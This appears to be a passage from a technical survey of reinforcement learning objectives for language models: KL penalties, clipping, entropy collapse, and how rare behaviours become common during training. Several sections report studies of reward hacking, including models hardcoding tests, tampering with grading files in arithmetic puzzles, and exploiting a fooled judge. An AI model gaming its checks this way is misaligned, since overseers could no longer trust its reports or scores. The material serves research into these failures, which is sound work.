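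On an image classification task where ordinary log loss can also be used, MaxRL did nearly as well as log loss when given enough attempts per image, while standard reinforcement learning hardly improved even with 1,024 attempts. On four mathematics benchmarks, language models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights did at least as well when trained with MaxRL as when trained with GRPO. With a perfect checker to pick out right answers, the GRPO models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same success rate.

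However, MaxRL does not remove the extreme optimum, because a policy that succeeds on every question maximizes both p and ln p, regardless of how it succeeds. The logarithm changes how much weight each question gets during training. If the only rewarded attempts at a hard programming task hardcode the tests, MaxRL will give these rare successes more weight than ordinary reinforcement learning would.

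*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to graded rewards by maximizing the average log-probability of exceeding a randomly chosen score. In the three-reply example, B and C both exceed any threshold between 0 and 1, but only C exceeds those between 1 and 1.1. At the start, training weights the lower thresholds by 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the upper ones by 1/0.1 = 10. The optimal policy still always gives C, but training pushes towards it more strongly. This can help. For example, on a task of making programs run faster, the model trained with GRPO ended up copying the original program, while the best of 1,024 samples from the new method ran 7.7 times as fast.

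Other methods change the optimum itself. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome, so training leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards. In the example, B would get 48%, C 52% and A none.

*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents its method as matching a distribution instead of maximizing a reward. The target distribution is proportional to the reference policy times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets its weight. A β of 15 worked best. With 32-billion-weight models, FlowRL averaged 48.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. A language model rated its solutions nearly twice as diverse as PPO's.

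Matching and maximizing differ less than their names suggest, because FlowRL's target has the same form as π\*. A multiplier of 15 corresponds to β = 0.067 in the notation above, which would give C about 60% and B about 40%. FlowRL also divides log-probabilities by the length of the reply to keep training stable. Taken literally, this division multiplies the effect of a reward difference on the target's log-ratio by 1,000 for two replies of 1,000 tokens each. The diversity of FlowRL's replies therefore probably comes more from how it trains than from an optimum that favors high-reward replies less strongly.

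### How selection gets back into log-loss training

A model that matches its training data perfectly is safe only if the data are safe. Korbak and colleagues note that language models reproduce the offensiveness, bias and dishonesty in their training text. If reply C in the example were dangerous, a model that fitted the data perfectly would give it to one user in ten. Log loss, like a KL limit, also protects only weakly against rare outputs. A model that spends 1% of its probability on replies that never appear in the data, and otherwise matches the data, has a loss only 0.01 nats above the minimum.

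A prompt can also select which replies a model gives. Suppose the training text states each reply's score just before the reply. A model that fits this text perfectly will give C every time the prompt states a score of 1.1, although C makes up only 10% of the data. The user selects C by choosing the score, and the model follows that choice because it was trained with log loss on this text. A prompt that states a score of 5 matches nothing in the data, so the loss does not determine what the model will do.

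Developers also choose which data to keep. For *AlphaStar Unplugged*, a 2023 project on the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers trained an agent to imitate human games and then fine-tuned it on top-tier games only. This shifts the agent towards stronger play but cannot take it far beyond what people had done. A model can improve further when it generates its own training data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that log-loss training on reward-weighted samples fits the model to a new distribution, in which each output's probability is proportional to its old probability times its reward. Each repetition multiplies by the reward again, which further favours high-reward outputs.

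*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out how fast this happens. In its model, people see several outputs and pick one with probability proportional to e^r. The next model trains on the picks with log loss, and the cycle repeats. When people choose from a very large number of outputs, t rounds give exactly the KL-regularized optimum with β = 1/t. The rows for β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 in the table above therefore also show the results of 1, 10 and 100 rounds of log-loss training, although no round maximizes a reward. The process is slower with fewer options, because a choice among K outputs can raise an output's probability at most K-fold per round.

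Mixing in fresh data limits the drift. If half of the training data in every round came from the original distribution, the example would settle at about 39% A, 43% B and 18% C. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers people whose tastes shift towards whatever the model shows them. Without fresh data, the model can then collapse onto any output with a large enough head start, even one that people did not originally like best. With enough fresh data, it reaches the same mixture from every starting point. But in image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model when some of the people choosing were trying to mislead it.

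## Clipping, trust regions and entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning

A KL penalty changes which policy scores best. Reinforcement learning algorithms also restrict how far the policy moves in each update, and some reward it for keeping its actions varied. Engineers use these methods mainly to keep training stable. They may also keep the policy away from extreme optima, depending on whether their effect lasts for the whole run.

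### Limits on each update

Rollouts from one policy give reliable estimates only for policies close to it. An update that is too large can ruin the policy, which then generates the next batch of rollouts. To prevent this, *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO, 2015) caps the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. The theoretical version applies the cap in every state, but the practical algorithm caps the average over states, which performed about as well in the paper's experiments.

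PPO replaces the cap with a simpler rule, which GRPO also uses. Each sampled reply gets an advantage, which is positive if the reply did better than expected and negative if it did worse. In GRPO, the advantage is the reply's reward minus the average for its group, often divided by the group's standard deviation. Each token in the reply also has a ratio, which is its current probability divided by its probability when the batch was sampled. With the usual band of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a positive advantage loses its gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage loses it once its ratio falls below 0.8. For example, a token with a positive advantage and a starting probability of 0.10 loses its gradient once its probability passes 0.12. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the token keeps its gradient, so training can correct the change.

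### How small steps add up

Both rules limit change relative to the latest policy, so the limit moves with it. Suppose a token's probability starts at one in a million and can grow at most 1.2-fold per update. It can reach 6 in a million after 10 updates, 0.9% after 50 and just over one half after 72. If it can fall by at most 20% per update, it can drop from one half to one in a million in 59 updates. The *DeepSeek-V3.2* report (2025) describes thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so a limit that looks strict for one update rules out very little over a whole run. The growth calculation assumes that every batch contains the token and rewards it, which is unlikely while the token is so rare.

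A cap on KL divergence restricts rare tokens even less. TRPO averages the divergence over the old policy's choices, which almost never include the rare token. If the policy makes a single choice between this token and everything else, and the cap is 0.01 nats per update, the first update can raise the token's probability from one in a million to 1%, and the eleventh can raise it past one half.

A KL penalty measured from a fixed reference policy, by contrast, never resets, so it continues to penalize earlier movement. If choosing the token earns 1 point more than anything else, its odds at the KL-regularized optimum are e^(1/β) times its original odds, where β is the strength of the penalty.

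| Limit | Measured from | What can happen to a token that starts at one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| KL cap of 0.01 nats | Previous policy | Passes one half in 11 updates |
| Ratio of at most 1.2 | Previous policy | Passes one half in 72 updates |
| Ratio of at most 1.28 | Previous policy | Passes one half in 54 updates |
| KL penalty with β = 0.1 | Fixed reference | Settles at 2.2%, however long training lasts |
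| KL penalty with β = 0.04 | Fixed reference | Settles above 99.99% |

Only the penalty with β = 0.1 keeps the token rare. At β = 0.04, the penalty applies throughout the run but is too weak to outweigh a reward of 1 point.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run only if its reference stays fixed. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch with GRPO and penalized divergence from the policy that had produced the latest batch, so the penalty was another limit on each update. Without it, the error rate rose during training on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. Ackermann and colleagues reset the reference during training, so their penalty limited how far the policy moved between resets. They also tried keeping the original reference and weakening the penalty in stages, which did better than a constant penalty but not as well as the resets.

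The penalty may also affect training differently than its formula suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a popular way of estimating the KL divergence from samples gives biased gradients. The DeepSeek report describes the same problem. The usual estimator can give an enormous weight to a token that has become much less likely than it is under the reference policy, and the resulting noise degrades the model's outputs, so DeepSeek corrected the estimator.

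### Why clipping does not enforce the band

At the first gradient step on a new batch, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. With only one step per batch, clipping never applies. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) points out that the size of the first step depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective, and that this step can move the policy well outside the clipping band.

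Once a ratio is outside the band, clipping removes that token's own gradient but does not pull the ratio back. Gradients from other tokens can push the ratio further out because all tokens share the same weights, and momentum from earlier steps can too. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proved that this happens whenever the total gradient points in roughly the same direction as the token's own gradient did before clipping removed it. The condition held for 25% to 45% of a million samples, depending on the task. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all of the tasks, although the band ended at 1.2.

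Even when the ratio stays inside the band, the probabilities of other actions can change a lot. Suppose a policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. The first can stay at 0.5 while the second falls to almost zero and the third rises to almost 0.5. Every measured ratio is then 1, but the KL divergence of the old policy from the new one grows without limit as the second action's probability approaches zero.

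The band is also a poor fit for language models, which choose among a very large number of tokens. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes in a token's probability. A rise from 0.01% to 1% gives a ratio of 100, far outside the band, although it moves only about 1% of the probability. A fall from 99% to 80% gives a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the band, although it moves 19%. Clipping therefore slows the growth of rare tokens most, which hinders strange new behaviour and useful discoveries equally.

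Even so, the policy as a whole may change slowly. In a simulated walking task, Engstrom's team found that PPO's ratios repeatedly left the clipping range, while the average KL divergence between successive policies stayed about as small as under TRPO. Clipping may not be why the divergence stayed small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that PPO performed just as well in the team's tests without clipping, provided it kept various other implementation details.

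The evidence on whether language models need clipping is mixed. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found that training collapsed without clipping, while GRPO's weighting of each token by its ratio made almost no difference. But Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, removed clipping and got a stable run with good test results. They attribute this to taking few gradient steps per batch. Clipping probably matters most when engineers reuse each batch for many steps.

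### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

An entropy bonus adds αH to the objective, where H is the policy entropy and α is the weight of the bonus. For language models, H is usually the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. The entropy at each position is 0 if the model puts all the probability on one token and 0.69 nats if it splits the probability evenly between two.

With K possible tokens, the entropy H equals ln K minus the KL divergence of the policy from the uniform distribution. The bonus is therefore a KL penalty whose reference policy picks tokens uniformly at random. It makes the policy less certain but does not favor sensible alternatives over senseless ones.

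Without such a measure, entropy tends to fall quickly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, studied this "entropy collapse" and found that one formula related entropy to the test score R:

R = −a e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and its training data. e^H is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy, and the score rises linearly as this number falls. At H = 0 only one token remains possible, and the score reaches its ceiling of b − a. With invented values of a = 0.4 and b = 1, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.25 scores 49% and cannot exceed 60%.

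Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to 11 models trained without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the run, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. This closely matches the formula, which predicts 75% of the possible gain when entropy falls by 73% from a starting value of 0.25. Constants fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about one percentage point. For a given model, the constants were the same for all three reinforcement learning algorithms they used.

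Entropy collapses because training mostly rewards what the model already does. Suppose a model picks one word 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, for an entropy of 0.33. If the common word is rewarded and rises to 95%, entropy falls to 0.20. If the rare word is rewarded and rises to 15%, entropy rises to 0.42, but the model samples the common word nine times as often. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that penalizing a common wrong choice raises entropy, while penalizing a rare one lowers it.

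Cui and colleagues express the change in entropy as a covariance between a token's log-probability and its update, and report that this matched the measured changes exactly. Hao and colleagues found that this estimate had almost no correlation with the true changes for individual tokens, and derived a more accurate one whose correlation was about 0.4. The two papers disagree about the mechanism, but this does not affect the fitted relationship between entropy and score.

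However, the ceiling does not apply to all reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with an adaptive bonus that switched on only when entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that level. Accuracy on a competition test kept rising and overtook that of the model trained without the bonus. Cui and colleagues fitted the formula only to runs without measures to maintain entropy, and they proposed two such measures. One applies a KL penalty only to the small share of tokens that reduce entropy most. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a documentation page for this method, reports that the method kept entropy more than ten times as high as in ordinary training and raised the average score of a 32-billion-weight model from 45.8% to 52.2%.

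### What makes entropy fall faster or slower

Jin's team varied three aspects of training. The first was the clipping band. Raising its upper end from 1.2 to 1.28 prevented the collapse and increased entropy, because rare tokens in good replies could grow further before losing their gradient. Lowering the lower end from 0.8 to 0.72 made the collapse worse, because rare tokens in bad replies could shrink further. Raising the lower end to 0.88 made the collapse less severe.

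They also varied how many gradient steps the model took on each batch, from one to four. With more steps, entropy fell faster with the standard band and rose faster with the wider one. Training reward increased, but average accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by less than one percentage point. The share of problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell, which suggests overfitting.

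Less varied training problems also led to lower entropy. Even so, a model trained on about 600 problems did about as well as one trained on 17,000.

Collapse occurred alongside poor calibration. After training, the model assigned higher probabilities to both its right and wrong replies, and the gap between them narrowed. A negative entropy bonus, which rewards certainty, made both problems worse, and a positive one reduced them.

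Too much entropy is also harmful. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantile Advantage Estimation* that the wider band made entropy surge early in training, after which accuracy stalled. A fixed entropy bonus can also make entropy rise uncontrollably. If every sampled reply to a prompt earns the same reward, all their advantages are zero, and the bonus is the only part of the objective still changing the policy on that prompt.

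*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces OPEFO, a method meant to balance the two dangers. OPEFO estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy, then scales the entropy-raising and entropy-lowering updates so that their effects cancel. If the entropy-lowering updates total 3 units and the entropy-raising ones total 1, it multiplies the first group by 0.5 and the second by 1.5, so that each totals 1.5.

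With ordinary GRPO, the entropy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.25 to nearly zero, mostly within 50 steps. With a fixed entropy bonus, it grew uncontrollably after about 400 steps, while with OPEFO it stayed stable.

| Training method | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| GRPO, eight steps per batch | 45.5% |
| GRPO with a fixed entropy bonus | 47.8% |
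| GRPO with the upper end of the band at 1.28 | 49.8% |
| GRPO, one step per batch | 50.1% |
| OPEFO, one step per batch | 52.4% |

Taking one step per batch accounted for two-thirds of OPEFO's advantage over ordinary GRPO but did not prevent the collapse. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, which weakens the evidence from the remaining 2.3 points.

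### Two senses of "extreme"

Low entropy is poor evidence that a policy has reached an extreme optimum, because a collapsed policy's reward may be far from the maximum. For example, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has zero entropy and receives no reward. A policy could also keep a high entropy while exploiting a flawed reward in many ways.

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used certainty itself as the objective and trained models to be confident in their own replies, without any information about which were right. Most of the models improved for about 20 steps, largely because they followed instructions better. Optimizing this flawed objective further then reduced their performance, eventually to below where it had started.

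When the reward depends on correct answers, entropy collapse usually has the unintended effect of ending optimization early. As the sampled replies become alike, they earn the same reward, their advantages shrink to zero and the policy stops changing. The model may then never again sample a better solution that it used to try occasionally, or a stranger way to exploit the reward.

Entropy collapse only partly limits optimization, because a collapsed policy can still score very well with the behaviors it has already found. In Xu's experiments, the two versions of GRPO had the lowest entropy of all the methods and reached the highest training rewards. Remedies for collapse let the search continue for longer, so over a long run reinforcement learning optimizes the reward harder, including any mistakes in it.

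### How often training still uses a KL penalty

Of the devices described here, only a sufficiently strong KL penalty to a fixed reference limits how far a policy can move towards a rare behaviour over a whole run. Many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. *MiMo* (2025), which describes a family of reasoning models, credits its removal with unleashing "the full potential of the policy model" without making training unstable. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open family of language models, calls the removal common practice and reports no over-optimization as a result. Both projects also raised the upper end of the clipping band. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while reasoning, sets the penalty's strength to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, omits the penalty because the policy and the reference model did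 not both fit in memory.

DeepSeek-V3.2's training objective includes a KL penalty, but DeepSeek found that the best strength varied by subject and that a weak penalty, or none, could improve results in mathematics. To further limit each update, training ignores a bad reply if the policy has already moved too far from the one that produced it.

Some specialized projects keep the penalty. *ReviewGuard* (2026), a system that helps with peer review, sets its strength to 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for research on catalysts, uses it to prevent garbled language and "exploitative outputs". The penalty also remains standard in training from human feedback.

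These reports suggest that developers weaken or drop the penalty mainly where a program can check the answer, but the sample is small, and companies that keep their methods secret may do something else. Weakening the penalty is reasonable if the check is sound, since the designers want the policy to move a long way towards right answers. But models can fool grading programs too, as some have done by hardcoding test cases. Dymetman notes that without a penalty, the objective makes no reference to the original model. How far the policy moves then depends on how long training lasts, how large its steps are and which replies it samples.

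## What reinforcement learning can find by sampling its own behaviour

When the KL penalty is weak or absent, little in the objective stops a policy from moving all the way to an extreme optimum. But training can reward a reply only after the policy has sampled it, so what reinforcement learning can reach depends heavily on how rare a reply can be at the start and still become the policy's usual output.

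### Why rare actions grow slowly

A policy that chooses one action from a list can give each action a score θ(a) and turn the scores into probabilities π(a) with the softmax function, as a classifier does. Its average reward J is the sum of π(b) r(b) over all actions b, where r(b) is the reward for action b. The slope of J with respect to one score follows in two steps.

1. If θ(a) rises slightly, π(a) rises at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)), and the probability of every other action b falls at the rate π(a)π(b).
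2. Multiplying each change by that action's reward and adding them all up gives π(a)r(a) − π(a)J.

The result is the softmax policy gradient:

push on action a = π(a) × (r(a) − J)

The bracketed term is the action's advantage. Even an action with a large advantage gets almost no push if the policy almost never takes it. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the version for tasks with many situations, where the push is also proportional to how often the policy reaches the situation.

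Suppose one action earns 1, its only alternative earns 0, and the rewarded action has probability p. The gap between their scores widens at a rate of 2p(1 − p), and p rises at p(1 − p) times that rate, so

dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

where t is again the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. While p is small, 1/p falls by about 2 per unit of time. The table compares this with log loss when the data always contain the right action, where the push is 1 − p and so has almost full strength however rare the action is.

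| Starting probability | Time to reach one half, maximizing reward | Time to reach one half, log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6.6 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 54 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 506 | 4.0 |
| 1 in a million | 500,013 | 7.4 |

An action that starts with a probability of one in a million spends about 499,500 of its 500,013 units of time reaching 1 in 1,000, so nothing seems to happen for nearly the whole period. If there are many equally unlikely alternatives instead of one, the total time roughly doubles to a million units.

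The best action can also become less likely at first if it is rare. Suppose three actions earn 1, 0.5 and 0, and the policy takes them 0.1%, 94.9% and 5% of the time. The middle action is only slightly better than average, but the policy takes it so often that the gradient raises its score 44 times as fast as the best action's. As a result, the best action's probability initially falls by about 2% per unit of time. Mei (2026) calls this self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Mei proves that a modified gradient, which favours surprising actions that turn out well, can escape in a time that grows only with the logarithm of the initial probability ratio. The proof covers policies with separate scores for each situation, and Mei gives a counterexample for policies that share weights between situations, as language models do.

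These calculations use exact gradients. Training with exact gradients eventually reaches the best policy, but *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes tasks on which this takes exponential time or longer. When gradients are estimated from samples, training can't reinforce an action until a rollout includes it, which takes a million rollouts on average for a one-in-a-million action.

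### What group normalization adds

GRPO usually divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. If one of 16 replies to a prompt gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets an advantage of 0.9375/0.242, or about 3.9, and each failure gets −0.26. If eight of the 16 succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1. In general, when a share q of the group succeeds, each success gets √((1 − q)/q). Some software uses the slightly larger sample standard deviation, which lowers the advantage in the first example to 3.75.

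Normalization boosts a rare success only when a sampled group contains one. With groups of 16, a reply with a one-in-a-million chance appears in about one group in 62,500. If every reply in the other groups fails, their advantages are all zero, so normalization does nothing there to make the rare reply more likely.

Whether training can reach an extreme optimum depends less on the optimum's starting probability than on whether partial versions of it also score well. Suppose a reply needs two unusual features, each with an independent chance of 1 in 1,000, so that both occur in one reply in a million. If the first feature earns part of the reward by itself, training can make it common, and the complete reply then has a chance of 1 in 1,000. The exclamation marks in the customer service example work this way, with 30 small stages instead of two.

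### Why training tends to end near its starting point

Learning from its own samples also affects which of several good solutions a policy reaches. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained dozens of models each with GRPO and supervised fine-tuning, and used no KL penalty. At equal performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept more of their old abilities and stayed closer to the original model in KL divergence.

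To find out why, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, counting any digit of the right parity as a correct answer. The KL divergence from the original network explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models, it explained 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from producing a model close to the original, rather than from anything special in its updates.

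They also tested whether the cause was learning from failures, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't do. A version of reinforcement learning that used only the successful samples behaved much like GRPO, while an offline method that used failures behaved much like supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with *Retaining by Doing*, which concluded that the difference comes from training on the model's own samples.

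Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions on the available policies, training converges to the policy closest in KL to the starting policy among those that always succeed. The proof treats training as alternating between filtering the policy's outputs to keep the successes and refitting the policy to them. The softmax gradient derived above behaves somewhat differently, because when two actions are equally good, it pushes harder on the more common one.

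For example, suppose the three replies from earlier start at 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C, and that B and C both earn 1. The closest policy that always succeeds gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. Following the exact gradient until the policy succeeds 98.7% of the time gives B 94.2% and C 4.5%. This policy is still close to its start, at a KL of 0.99 nats compared with a minimum of 0.84 for the same success rate. But staying close in KL protects old skills better than it protects honest ways of doing the new task. If B is a trick that the grader accepts and C is an honest solution, training has cut the honest solution from 10% to 4.5% even though it scores just as well as the trick.

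### Whether training finds anything new

If reinforcement learning mostly reweights what a model already does, it may be unable to discover solutions the model could not already produce. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better when k was small, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts.

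Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The team read the original model's solutions to 25 very hard arithmetic problems that it had answered correctly at least once, and found valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the original models could already produce the trained models' reasoning. In contrast, they found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, can add new reasoning patterns. Based on the table of growth times, this may be because log loss pushes hard even on an answer that the model would never have sampled.

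The curves cross because training raises the pass rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose the original model solves one problem on 20% of attempts and another on 2%, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0.01%. The average pass rate rises from 11% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the original model almost always solves both problems, while the trained model solves the second only 2.5% of the time.

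Others have reported that training can widen the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) note earlier reports of wider coverage after prolonged training. In their own experiments, they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and a Gemma model with 12 billion on 48,000 mathematics problems, and saw coverage widen in some cases and narrow in others. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was a higher Pass@1 and a lower Pass@1024, as Yue and colleagues had found.

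The original Qwen model rarely succeeded at a task called BoxNet. Training raised its success rate on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contest problems, the direction of the change depended on whether the training data included some programming. Training can therefore either narrow or widen what a model can do.

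Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies each model used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 for the original model to 2.66 for the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, all 16 of the original model's solutions compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 used binary search.

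The 12.7% is weak evidence of invention, because a rare strategy can easily be absent from 16 samples. A strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in them, and one that it uses 1% of the time has an 85% chance. The BoxNet result could also arise without new strategies. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has a 10% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises its success rate to once in 1,000, that chance rises to 64%. Cheng's team proves that amplifying rare but valid strategies can widen coverage, and suppressing them can narrow it, even if the model gains no new strategies.

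A softmax gives every possible reply some probability, so asking whether a model could ever produce a given reply can't settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues concede that random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. It is more useful to ask whether a reply is likely enough to appear within a practical number of training rollouts. By that standard, making a very rare behaviour 1,000 times more common is a real discovery, whether the behaviour is a proof technique or a way to cheat.

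### How much information a run receives

Another argument that reinforcement learning has limited reach is that right-or-wrong rewards carry little information. Such a reward carries at most one bit per rollout, and only if the policy succeeds half the time. The average falls to 0.08 bits at a success rate of 1% and to 0.00002 bits at a rate of one in a million. At that last rate, it takes about a million rollouts to supply the 20 bits needed to single out a one-in-a-million reply.

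*LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this to whole runs. Its experiment used 32 sampled solutions to each of about 10,000 mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, or about 320,000 bits at one bit per solution. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million rollouts and so received at most 5.3 million bits. Both amounts are small for networks with billions of weights.

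In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, which he estimates supplies about 3 bits per token for most of training. A reasoning model may generate more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit of feedback, and a model working on a long task may generate more than a million. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training. He cautions that these bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, that partial credit could supply more, and that much of the information in ordinary text is of little use. His best guess is that reinforcement learning can still make models very capable at the tasks they train on, but that this ability will carry over less to other tasks.

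Beren Millidge's *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) tries to explain why reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps, even though it supplies few bits of information. Millidge argues that those bits all concern success at the task, whereas most of the bits in pretraining concern which word comes next, which matters little to the outcome and acts as noise. On this account, reinforcement learning works only when the original model needs to change by a small number of bits, so it could not teach a network language from scratch.

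Millidge calls the argument speculative, and one piece of its evidence is doubtful. This is the claim that repeated supervised training on a model's own successes works less well than reinforcement learning, because training the model to predict every token drowns out the useful signal. In the *RL's Razor* experiments on science questions, however, training only on newly sampled successes did about as well as GRPO. The main point still holds, because those successes were also selected for the task.

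The bit count does little to rule out extreme optima. The six-digit service code takes 20 bits to specify, and the arbitrary 100-token string discussed earlier takes about 1,700, so both fit easily within the 320,000. Training can't find the string because no partial version of it earns any reward. A low information rate makes it hard to teach a policy many detailed new facts, but a reward exploit is often a single simple behaviour.

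### How exploits grow from rare to common

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) tracked such a habit from its beginnings. They gave language models arithmetic puzzles along with the program that tested the answers. A model could pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files, and the reward was the same either way. A separate check, not used in training, showed which replies were honest.

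They first trained eight ordinary models this way. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the puzzles. They then fine-tuned the six on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which were cheats, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The cheating rate was close to zero when reinforcement learning began, but it peaked at 80% to 90% in two of the models, which had 7 and 8 billion weights. In the final evaluation, the 7-billion-weight model cheated on 85% of puzzles when sampling normally and on 96% when it always chose the most likely token. Some models stopped producing correct solutions they had previously been able to find.

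Seeding did not always have this effect. One model with 8 billion weights stayed near zero, and two smaller ones stayed below 20%. In further tests on three small models, replacing more of the honest examples with cheating ones made cheating increase sharply sooner. The experiment suggests that many models fail to exploit a flawed reward because they seldom try to, and that a small amount of contaminated data can remove this protection.

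*Which Loopholes Get Found* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) measured the protection more directly. A policy was trained on mathematics problems, with rewards from a language model judge that could be fooled by 14 known kinds of empty answer, such as a lone bracket. Before training, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 replies were of these kinds, and none of the kinds took hold within 300 steps of ordinary training. The team then seeded each kind by fine-tuning the policy to produce it at a chosen rate, and calculated its exposure, which is how often the policy gives that answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

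In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the exploit with the highest exposure did so first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit in only six of these runs. Exploits took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and the number of steps this took was nearly inversely proportional to their exposure, much like the growth times in the table above. Exploits took hold only on hard problems, partly because of group normalization. Honest successes were scarce on these problems, so each accepted exploit got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on easy ones.

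An exploit that works on any prompt has a further advantage over an honest solution. Cheng's training run sampled about 1.6 million replies, but only about 34 for each problem. If the model produced the insight needed for one problem only once in 1,000 attempts, that insight would probably never have appeared, whereas an equally rare exploit would have appeared about 1,600 times. Because every prompt uses the same weights, each appearance would have made the exploit more likely on all of them.

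*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a blog post from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports how long a harmless exploit took to grow. The company's researchers had a model with a billion weights write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories at the start | Steps until half the stories contained it |
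|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

"Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only seven more steps, so rarity slowed growth much less here than under the exact gradient. The post goes further than its data support when it concludes that there is no "rarity floor" and that any word with a nonzero probability is on its way to being amplified. All the starting shares are multiples of 1 in 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably rests on a single story. With 128 stories per step, a word with a share of 1 in 640 turns up about once every five steps, but a word with a share of one in a million would turn up about once every 7,800 steps.

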